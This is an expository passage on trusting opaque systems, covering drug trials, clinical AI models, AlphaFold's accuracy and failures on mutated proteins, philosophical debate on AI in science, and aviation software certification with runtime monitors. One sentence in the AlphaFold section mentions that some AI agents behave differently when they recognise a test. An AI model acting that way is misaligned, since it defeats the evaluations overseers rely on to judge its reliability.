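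The trials that establish a drug's benefit are usually too small to rule out rare harms. By the 3/n bound, if none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could be harmed. The antibiotic chloramphenicol, which came into use in the late 1940s, destroyed the bone marrow of roughly one patient in 30,000. To rule out a rate that low, researchers would have needed about 90,000 patients without a case. So regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after approval, and the first million users are in effect part of the test, though many probably don't know it.

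### When theory was wrong

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many extra heartbeats starting in the heart's lower chambers. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these beats very well. Many doctors prescribed them, reasoning that fewer extra beats should mean fewer sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this theory. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, a design that favoured the theory. Of these patients, 755 received one of the two drugs and 743 received a dummy pill. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 (3.5 per cent) on the dummy pill.

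If the drugs had made no difference, the 89 deaths should have split roughly evenly between the groups. They split 63 to 26, and chance produces a split that uneven less than once in several thousand trials. The researchers stopped giving the two drugs in 1989.

A doctor could hardly have noticed this in his own practice. Among 20 such patients, he would have expected to lose one or two in ten months with the drugs, and one or perhaps none without them. Each death would have looked as if it were caused by the disease. Meanwhile, the treatment was working by the only measure he could see, his patients' heart tracings.

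The doctors' theory was incomplete. Somebody who fully understood the heart would have known that these drugs can set off fatal rhythms in a damaged one. But the doctors couldn't tell that they were missing this, much as people are confident they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. A partial understanding of how a drug works is therefore a good reason to test it in a trial before prescribing it.

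### When nobody knew what to test

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It looked very safe because even very large doses did not kill laboratory mice. But a woman who took it between about three and five weeks after conception could have a baby with shortened or missing limbs. By the usual estimate, it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The maker withdrew it in Germany in November 1961, after a few doctors noticed that the mothers of these children had taken it.

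Thalidomide put adults to sleep as promised, but the harm appeared months later in babies exposed to it in the womb, so the users' experience was no evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the main protein it binds to until 2010. In 2018, they found that the drug makes human cells destroy another protein that limbs need to form, but does not have this effect on the mouse version. Knowing this in 1957 would have helped, because it would have shown that pregnant mice were the wrong animals to test.

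But rabbits do show the damage, so a maker who had tested the drug in several species during pregnancy could have found the danger without knowing how the drug caused it. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the FDA, did not know the mechanism either, but she kept it off the American market because she thought the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. Although the disaster concerned safety, the 1962 law that Congress passed in response also required makers to prove that their drugs work.

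A computer model can mislead in a similar way. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, as about one in ten did. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics. One model consisted of readable rules, and the computer scientist Rich Caruana (2017) said in a talk years later that one of them predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

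The rule fit the records. Asthmatics went to the doctor sooner, and because everyone knew they were in danger, hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

A neural network, a model whose workings people cannot easily read, predicted deaths most accurately, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients and used a simpler statistical formula instead. In 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, returned to the problem with a newer kind of model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each fact about the patient. This model had learned the same mistake about both chest pain and heart disease. Caruana's summary of a 2017 talk, published by AAAS as *Intelligible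 Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned these mistakes too, but nobody knew it at the time.

More testing on hospital records would not have exposed the rule, because the asthmatics in every new batch would also have received intensive care. The tests did not resemble the intended use, and someone who knew medicine had to read the model to see why.

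### Accuracy before explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they still can't fully explain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Plausible theories, meanwhile, have led doctors to harm patients. The philosopher Alex John London uses this history to argue that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, the medical profession should first ask for a demonstration that an AI system is accurate at a specific task, and should not reject the more accurate system because nobody can explain it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues against physicians using unexplained AI in straightforward ways, treats this as the best objection to its own position.

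One reply is that a drug's track record carries over to new places better than an AI model's. A pill that works in Lyon will probably work in Leeds, because patients' bodies are much alike. A model may depend on the make of the scanner or on how clerks fill in the records, so its performance can drop even in another hospital in the same city, as a critic quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* points out. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that explanation can support testing, because developers can use it to discard medically implausible models before an expensive trial. They also note that hospitals already demand some understanding of complex equipment and let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because these can fail in ways that somebody has to control.

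London can accept much of this. If a model's record doesn't carry over to another hospital, that hospital can test the model again. He could also say that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who dies under present care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to answer a different question. This is right, but the researchers noticed the difference because they could read the rule. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations of AI models are often unreliable, so they are better used to suggest what to test than to replace the test.

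The largest trial of this kind so far supports London. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read each one. In the other, AI software scored each examination for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 per cent less reading work for the radiologists.

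To find out how many cancers the radiologists missed, the researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers showed what they had set out to show, that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, but they did not show that AI lowers it, since the range includes 1. The university's headline about "fewer missed cancer cases" is true of the count, 82 against 93, but chance could easily produce a gap of eleven.

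Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8 per cent in the group screened without AI to 80.5 per cent in the AI group. Most of this rise came from extra detections. Screening found 338 cancers and missed 82 in the AI group, and found 262 in the other group. If some of the 76 extra cancers would never have troubled the women who had them, the real gain is smaller. False alarms did not increase. This record is good enough to justify relying on the software for screening much like Sweden's, without an explanation of how it scores an image.

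### The doctor as a spare part

Under both methods in the Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so radiologists can take over if the software fails. This backup is useful only if they stay skilled at reading mammograms.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doctors who have worked with AI may become worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, without it. The researchers studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out adenomas, and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4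 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5.

Nobody had randomised the doctors, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Busier doctors may find less, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, found per examination did not change. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would also expect if those starting rates had been partly luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. An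 editorial on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets that study's results as a sign that doctors learn from the software.

So the loss of skill is a reasonable suspicion but not yet an established effect. If it is real, Budzyń and colleagues point out, trials comparing AI with unaided doctors may partly measure how much worse the unaided doctors have become. With AI switched on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was more than the 22.4 per cent they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4 per cent they found before the software arrived.

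### Intellectual debt

When people use an answer that nobody can explain, they take on what Zittrain calls intellectual debt, by analogy with technical debt, the programmers' term for hasty fixes in software. They get the benefit now, but the explanation may come a century later, as it did with aspirin, or never. Zittrain doesn't think this is always a mistake. He says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

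He worries more about how these debts interact as they accumulate. A drug that is safe by itself may be dangerous with another, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs. Ruling out a side effect as common as one in 1,000 from observed outcomes alone would take 3,000 patients per pair, or about 1.5 billion patients for all the pairs.

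Terfenadine, a hay fever pill that went on sale in the United States in 1985, shows how a drug that most people take safely can become dangerous in combination with another. Millions of people took it without trouble. But the body clears it with a liver enzyme that ketoconazole, a drug for fungal infections, blocks. In some people who took both, terfenadine built up in the blood and disturbed the heartbeat, occasionally fatally. It was off the American market by 1998. Pharmacologists now test new drugs against the ten or so main liver enzymes. For a thousand drugs that means some 10,000 laboratory tests, which is feasible, and the results predict many dangerous pairs that no patient has yet taken. Pharmacologists can make these predictions without knowing how the drugs treat illness, because they only need to know how each drug interacts with the enzymes.

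Zittrain expects AI models to multiply the problem, because they will increasingly take in one another's output. His example is a used book about flies that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011 for 1.7 and 2.1 million dollars. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's set its own at 1.27059 times the first. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

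0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27,

and 44 rounds are enough to take a book from 50 dollars to 1.7 million.

The booksellers' case is a good example of interaction but an odd example of intellectual debt, since a child could understand either pricing rule. The sellers got into trouble because nobody had looked at the two rules together. Zittrain mainly proposes a public balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which to explain first. He would spend little effort on explaining pizza recipes invented by AI and a lot on explaining predictions about patients' health. Such a list would have helped with aspirin and lithium. To catch the booksellers' problem, somebody would also have had to record which programs were reading each other's prices.

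## Protein structures predicted by AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Aspirin, for instance, blocks a channel in an enzyme, so a chemist designing a better painkiller would like to know the shape of that channel.

Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids from its gene, but finding its shape by experiment takes months or years. By 2021 they had found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). Even for human proteins, experimentally determined structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021).

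For more than fifty years, researchers tried to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, largely succeeded in 2020. Two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists now use its predictions routinely, although nobody can explain in detail how the network arrives at them.

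### From sequence to shape

AlphaFold2 takes in a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins from other species and, where they exist, the known structures of a few related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when a matching mutation occurs in the other. Positions that change together across these related sequences are therefore probably close together in the fold.

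The network predicts a position in space for every atom except the hydrogens. It also gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is.

AlphaFold's network revises two tables, one about the related sequences and one about pairs of amino acids, in 48 successive blocks of calculation. The designers built some geometry into the second table. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two pairs in such triangles. A final stage turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure, and the whole network then runs again on its own output. DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, by adjusting tens of millions of numbers to make its predictions match those structures.

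Jumper and his colleagues can explain the triangles because they built them into the network, but the network's weights were set by training. To see what the trained network was doing, they extracted a provisional structure after each block, which gave 192 structures over four passes. For one protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all of them. They also trained versions with various components missing and found that many parts contributed to the accuracy. These experiments show when a shape appears, but they don't give biologists a rule they could apply to another protein.

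No group of specialists understands the parts between AlphaFold2's input and its output, whereas specialists in different fields can together understand a laptop. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. In a passage quoted in the slides *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, he adds that people can disagree about which steps are relevant, because one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial.

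Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible to know all the process's relevant elements. He was writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anybody to follow. In a weather simulation, though, each step applies equations that physicists wrote down. AlphaFold2 also has too many steps to follow, and nobody knows what most of its learned numbers represent. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, might remove the second obstacle, but the first would remain.

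### The blind test

The main evidence for AlphaFold2 came from CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers obtain structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet published, and release only the sequences. Competitors send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. Because the structures are still secret when predictions are made, nobody can tune a method to match them.

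Jumper and colleagues report that in the 2020 round, CASP14, AlphaFold2's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The measure ignores the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein, so it understates every method's error. On the organisers' summed score, AlphaFold2 got 244.0 and the runner-up got 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

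CASP14 covered only 87 protein domains, the roughly self-contained units into which longer chains fold. DeepMind then tested the network on structures that laboratories released after its training data ended. On 3,144 chains without a close relative in the training set, the median error was 1.46 ångströms. These chains were a fairer sample of the proteins biologists study, and predicting them included the harder task of placing the domains of a long chain correctly relative to each other.

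Crystallographers also test predictions when they use them. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein, so researchers often start from an approximate model and see whether it fits the measurements. A badly wrong model usually won't fit. Researchers have used AlphaFold2's predictions to solve structures they had failed to solve for years.

The confidence score also tracks the true accuracy fairly well. Across 10,795 chains the correlation was 0.76, so the score accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy. On average, a score of 90 goes with a measured accuracy of about 89 on the same scale. A chain's accuracy can still be much lower than its score, but biologists can use the high-scoring predictions and check the low-scoring ones in a laboratory. The developers also found two warning signs that don't depend on the score. Accuracy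 drops sharply when the network has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it is much lower for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins.

### Newer models and altered proteins

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. In a standard test, it placed small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position in about 81 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier method, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025). Open-source rivals such as Chai-1 and Boltz-1 reach similar accuracy. By June 2026, AlphaFold 3 was the de facto standard, and protein designers were building such models into their own tools, according to *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical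 Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026).

AlphaFold 3's confidence scores are not clearly better than AlphaFold2's. Feldman and his colleagues found that, on unfamiliar proteins, they tracked accuracy better for single chains but worse for complexes of several chains. Both versions usually produce five candidate structures and rank them. AlphaFold 3 ranked the most accurate one first about a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth for random picking. The five candidates are usually so alike that the wrong choice lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the worst losses reached 0.17.

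These results all concern natural proteins. Masters and colleagues tested what happens when a protein is changed in a way that should stop a molecule from binding. They used CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They made three altered versions of its sequence, each changing the eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, and gave each version to four models, including AlphaFold 3.

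The researchers first replaced all eleven amino acids in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what had held the ATP in place. All four models still put the ATP in the same position. Next, the researchers used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. Two models still placed the ATP entirely inside, and the other two moved it but kept it close by. Several predictions contained physically impossible overlaps between atoms. Finally, the researchers swapped each amino acid for one of very different size and polarity, and the models again mostly placed the ATP in the original site.

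Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the researchers ran physics simulations for comparison. In the simulations, ATP was bound to the natural enzyme 61 per cent of the time, to the glycine version 42 per cent of the time, and never to the other two. ATP might well have stayed bound to the glycine version, so that result is much weaker evidence against the models than the results for the crowded pocket.

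The researchers then made the same three kinds of change to 285 other complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly, it still put the small molecule in the same place. The researchers think the related sequences largely explain this. After a few changes to a protein, a database search still finds the same relatives, so a model receives almost the same evidence as before.

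Feldman and colleagues made larger changes to 200 proteins, choosing mutations likely to disrupt the fold. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same general fold, on average, for single-chain proteins with 40 per cent of their amino acids changed. It also tended to predict the original fold for fifteen proteins that the researchers had mutated in regions known from experiments to make the protein switch shape. The threshold for "the same fold" is loose, and the predictions did shift within it. Nobody tested the 200 mutants experimentally. But it is hard to believe that so many proteins would keep their fold after such extensive changes.

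Apparently these models depend heavily on what a protein's relatives look like, and less on how the particular chain would fold. This rarely matters for natural proteins, because evolution has mostly removed the chains that don't fold. Caruana's pneumonia model was accurate for a similar reason, as long as hospitals kept treating asthmatics aggressively. CASP tests cover cases like predicting the shape of a newly discovered bacterial protein. They don't cover whether a mutation destroys a protein, so a good CASP score gives a biologist little reason to rely on the model's answer to that question.

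### Who answers for the network?

Some philosophers think that a good record is not enough even for natural proteins. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Scientists work in groups, and each depends on work that he lacks the time or expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if he has good grounds to trust his colleagues, who can answer for what they did.
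3. An instrument cannot answer for anything. Relying on one is acceptable if somebody understands how it works and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody understands how an essentially opaque AI model reaches its results.
5. So nobody can take informed responsibility for it, and the usual account of how scientists may depend on each other does not cover it.

Koskinen thinks that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why it is all right to use such models, except when a model only suggests hypotheses that researchers then justify without it. She does not conclude that scientists should give them up.

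In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Jakob Ortmann (2025) replies with AlphaFold2 as his counterexample. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust. Someone must have shown empirically that the system is reliable in the context where scientists use it, and there must be researchers who can be trusted to have done the tests properly. On this view, people are still accountable for the tests. Similarly, a farmer could rely on the judges at a ploughing trial even if none of them could forge a plough.

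This seems right about step 3. People can vouch for an instrument by understanding it or by testing it thoroughly. The CASP assessors can state how far AlphaFold2's predictions were from the measured structures, and take responsibility for that statement, without knowing what any number in the network means. But they can vouch only for the kinds of protein they tested.

Another objection is that step 4 would rule out human scientists too, since nobody can fully follow a colleague's thinking. Koskinen answers that a scientist can give public reasons for a claim, so private thought processes don't have to justify it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques and cite her training and past accuracy, but she can't prove that these led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that developers can offer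 similar reasons for a model's output and can test them, for instance by masking the features that supposedly mattered and seeing whether the output changes. He also worries that Koskinen's view lets developers disclaim responsibility for systems whose training data and tests they chose. Koskinen replies that they may still be morally or legally responsible, though they can't vouch for the model's reasoning.

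Ortmann's position resembles computational reliabilism, which the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. It adapts the older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek say that scientists may believe a simulation's results if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable, even if they can't follow the calculation. They list four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, checks that the result survives changes in the assumptions, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

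Koskinen accepts this as a good description of what scientists do, but objects that it ignores the difference between relying on a thing and trusting a person. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that when the stakes are high, opacity can prevent a doctor from gaining knowledge from a system's output even if the system is reliable.

An older difficulty for reliabilism may be the most serious one here. A prediction belongs to many classes at once, and the process may be reliable for some and unreliable for others. AlphaFold 3's placement of ATP in CDK2 is reliable as a prediction about a natural enzyme. When the pocket is filled with phenylalanine, the protein still has nearly the same sequence as CDK2, but the prediction is wrong. Somebody has to judge which differences matter, and it helps to know a little about how the model works. Masters and his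 colleagues could guess where it would fail because they knew it looked up related proteins.

In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), Zakharova argues that the implicit principles AlphaFold uses count as scientific knowledge, even though no human can state them. Some of them may, but a model that puts ATP into a pocket with no room for it, as in the results above, has not fully learned one of the simplest principles, that two atoms can't be in the same place.

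### When a laboratory can check

AlphaFold is an unusually favourable example for Ortmann, because a protein's shape does not depend on the prediction, and a laboratory can measure it without using the network. When a crystallographer uses a prediction as a starting model and fits it to her X-ray data, the data help to justify the result. Even Koskinen could accept this, because she makes an exception for hypotheses.

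Her argument is stronger for predictions that nobody checks, including most of the roughly 200 million in DeepMind's public database. A biologist using one of these has only past tests and the confidence score to judge it by. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Crooked Timber (2026), paraphrasing Humphreys, suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of following the process. The farmer's rule, that relying on something is worthwhile when p < B/L, takes a similar approach.

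Suppose a laboratory would need twelve months to solve a structure itself. A good prediction saves all twelve, while a bad one wastes three months before someone notices, and the laboratory still has to solve the structure. So B is 12 and L is 12 + 3, or 15. Using predictions saves time on average as long as fewer than 12/15, or 80 per cent, are bad. A network far less accurate than AlphaFold2 would meet that standard. A mistake that reached patients would do far more harm, but a drug designed around a predicted structure still has to pass trials, which test the drug itself.

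So AlphaFold2 is a better example than manioc of a system that people can sensibly rely on though nobody understands it. It has been through thousands of trials, which resemble ordinary use for natural proteins, and a laboratory can expose a failure. The network also does not behave differently when tested, as some AI agents can when they recognise a test. It is more doubtful that failures are independent, because thousands of laboratories use the same few models. A flaw that affects one family of proteins will mislead everyone who studies that family, so their agreement does not show that a prediction is right.

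AlphaFold's example gives much less reason to trust models whose answers can't be checked by measurement. Koskinen worries particularly about classifiers that make value judgments. Suppose a network sorts people's answers to a questionnaire into "depressed" and "not depressed". Where the line falls depends partly on whether missing a sick person is worse than alarming a healthy one. Researchers can compare the network's results with a psychiatrist's, but the psychiatrist has also chosen where to draw the line, and can be asked to defend that choice.

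Even for proteins, biologists can keep checking predictions only if someone keeps doing experiments. The Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures, supplied both the examples that trained AlphaFold2 and many of the answers used to test it. A laboratory that accepts a prediction instead of solving the structure saves a year but adds no new experimental structure to the archive.

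## Aircraft software and the limits of testing

An airline passenger can judge the safety of her flight by how earlier flights went, much as a farmer judges a plough by how it has worked before. Airlines made about 40 million flights in 2024, and the industry counted seven fatal accidents among them. The passenger doesn't need to know that software moves the control surfaces on the wings, or how it calculates where to move them.

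The official who certifies a new type of airliner can't use that record, because it comes from other aircraft. He has to decide whether to allow software on passenger flights when it has never been used on one. A biologist who doubts one of AlphaFold2's predictions can check it in a laboratory before anything depends on it, but flight-control software acts on its output within a fraction of a second, before anyone can check it.

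### One failure in a billion hours

A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely. American guidance requires such failures to be so unlikely that not even one is expected across the working lives of all aircraft of one type. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised 2025) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that catastrophic failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

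By the farmer's rule, n clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/n. So the certifier needs

3/n = 1/1,000,000,000, or n = 3,000,000,000 hours.

A year has 8,766 hours, so one unit would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure. A thousand units running side by side would take 342 years.

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method solves this problem. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait, on average, about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

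When a program fails, programmers repair it, and its failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli looked at whether a tester could extrapolate from this improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on less than 0.08 per cent after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs would by then be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

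Testing takes so long partly because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and each could cause a failure. By the same calculation, a program that received one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second.

### An even chance

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

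Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt). Somebody with no idea of the rate might treat every value as equally likely beforehand. After the clean run, he should give each value a weight of t·e^(−λt), which favours low rates. The chance of s further clean hours is the average of e^(−λs) with those weights:

∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s), taking the integral over all λ from 0 upwards.

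If testing is the only evidence, a program that has run for some number of hours without failing has a one in two chance of failing within as many hours again. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, it has to run for about a billion hours without failing.

The result assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that later use resembles the test and that testers notice every failure. It also depends on how one represents initial ignorance of the rate. Another common choice, which gives low rates more weight from the start, raises the figure from 50 to 71 per cent, but the certifier still needs hundreds of millions of hours of testing. He can do much better only if he starts out knowing more, for instance if he has good reason to think the program contains no faults.

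### Three programs that fail together

Engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by installing three of each and using the majority output. If parts fail at random, two will rarely fail at the same moment. Three copies of one program would all contain the same bugs, so the equivalent for software is to have three teams each write their own version.

Butler and Finelli calculated how reliable a system running several versions of its software could be. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run in any given hour is about one in a hundred million. If they don't, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

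John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two typical versions would have failed together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were much more common, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones.

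An experiment like this can show that versions of mediocre quality share failures, but very good versions fail too rarely for it to rule out the same problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run them for a hundred years and probably never see a joint failure. If the tester then assumed that the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate would be more than 300 times lower than the true one. Bloomfield and Rushby still expect several different programs to be more reliable than one, but they say nobody can tell by how much in a particular case.

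### Reading the design

Certifiers get most of the evidence that testing can't provide by examining how the software was built. The work starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers work through the design to determine what would happen if each output were late, wrong or missing. If a failure could cause a fire, they try to remove the fuel. If they can't, they fit an extinguisher and then consider what would happen if it failed.

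DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept, sets five levels of care for software, based on the worst effect a failure could have. The rates below are limits on how often the dangerous event may happen, from all causes combined.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Event allowed per flight hour | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
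| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

At level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. No level requires the developer to measure the software's failure rate. People have published many methods for predicting that rate, including some based on how quickly testers find defects. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on these methods because they had not produced results "in which confidence can be placed".

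The developer must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this into three checks. Engineers show that the detailed specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code no requirement called for does no harm. The last check matters because a programmer who needs a sine function may install a whole mathematical library, and somebody has to make sure the rest of the library can't interfere with the flight.

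Designers also keep the critical parts small and separate from the rest, so that a fault in the cabin entertainment system can't reach the flight controls. The design must ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

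Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how reading a design could replace hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Suppose engineers who have done all this work are 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they are justified in expecting another 10n hours without failure, whereas a tester who knew nothing about the program could only give even odds on another n. So if the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours between them in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to start. The first year's flying then serves as the test for the second year, when more aircraft are in the air.

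The chance of failure depends mainly on how confident the certifier is that the program has no dangerous fault. Let q be the chance that it has one. A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the n hours of testing, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't matter in the next 10n hours. Even at the worst rate in between, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours is only about 0.72q. With q at 5 per cent, that is 3.6 per cent. But the aviation target allows only a 0.01 per cent chance over 100,000 hours, so the certifier would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that the program has no dangerous fault, and nobody can measure an engineer's confidence that finely.

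People believe the method works because software built this way has rarely brought down an airliner in decades of flying. So certifiers also rely on a track record, but it is the method's record, and they have to understand each new program well enough to tell whether its makers followed the method.

### Putting a guard on a network

A developer can't trace requirements to code in a trained neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that keep the aircraft above its stalling speed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that failure rates as low as one in a billion require near-complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong. They think such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, because training only shows that a network works on its training examples.

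They propose relying on the network as little as possible. A conventional program, which engineers can certify in the usual way, monitors the network and takes over if the network is about to do something dangerous. For example, an unmanned aircraft might be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The certifier then has to understand only those two systems, however well or badly the network flies the aircraft within that airspace.

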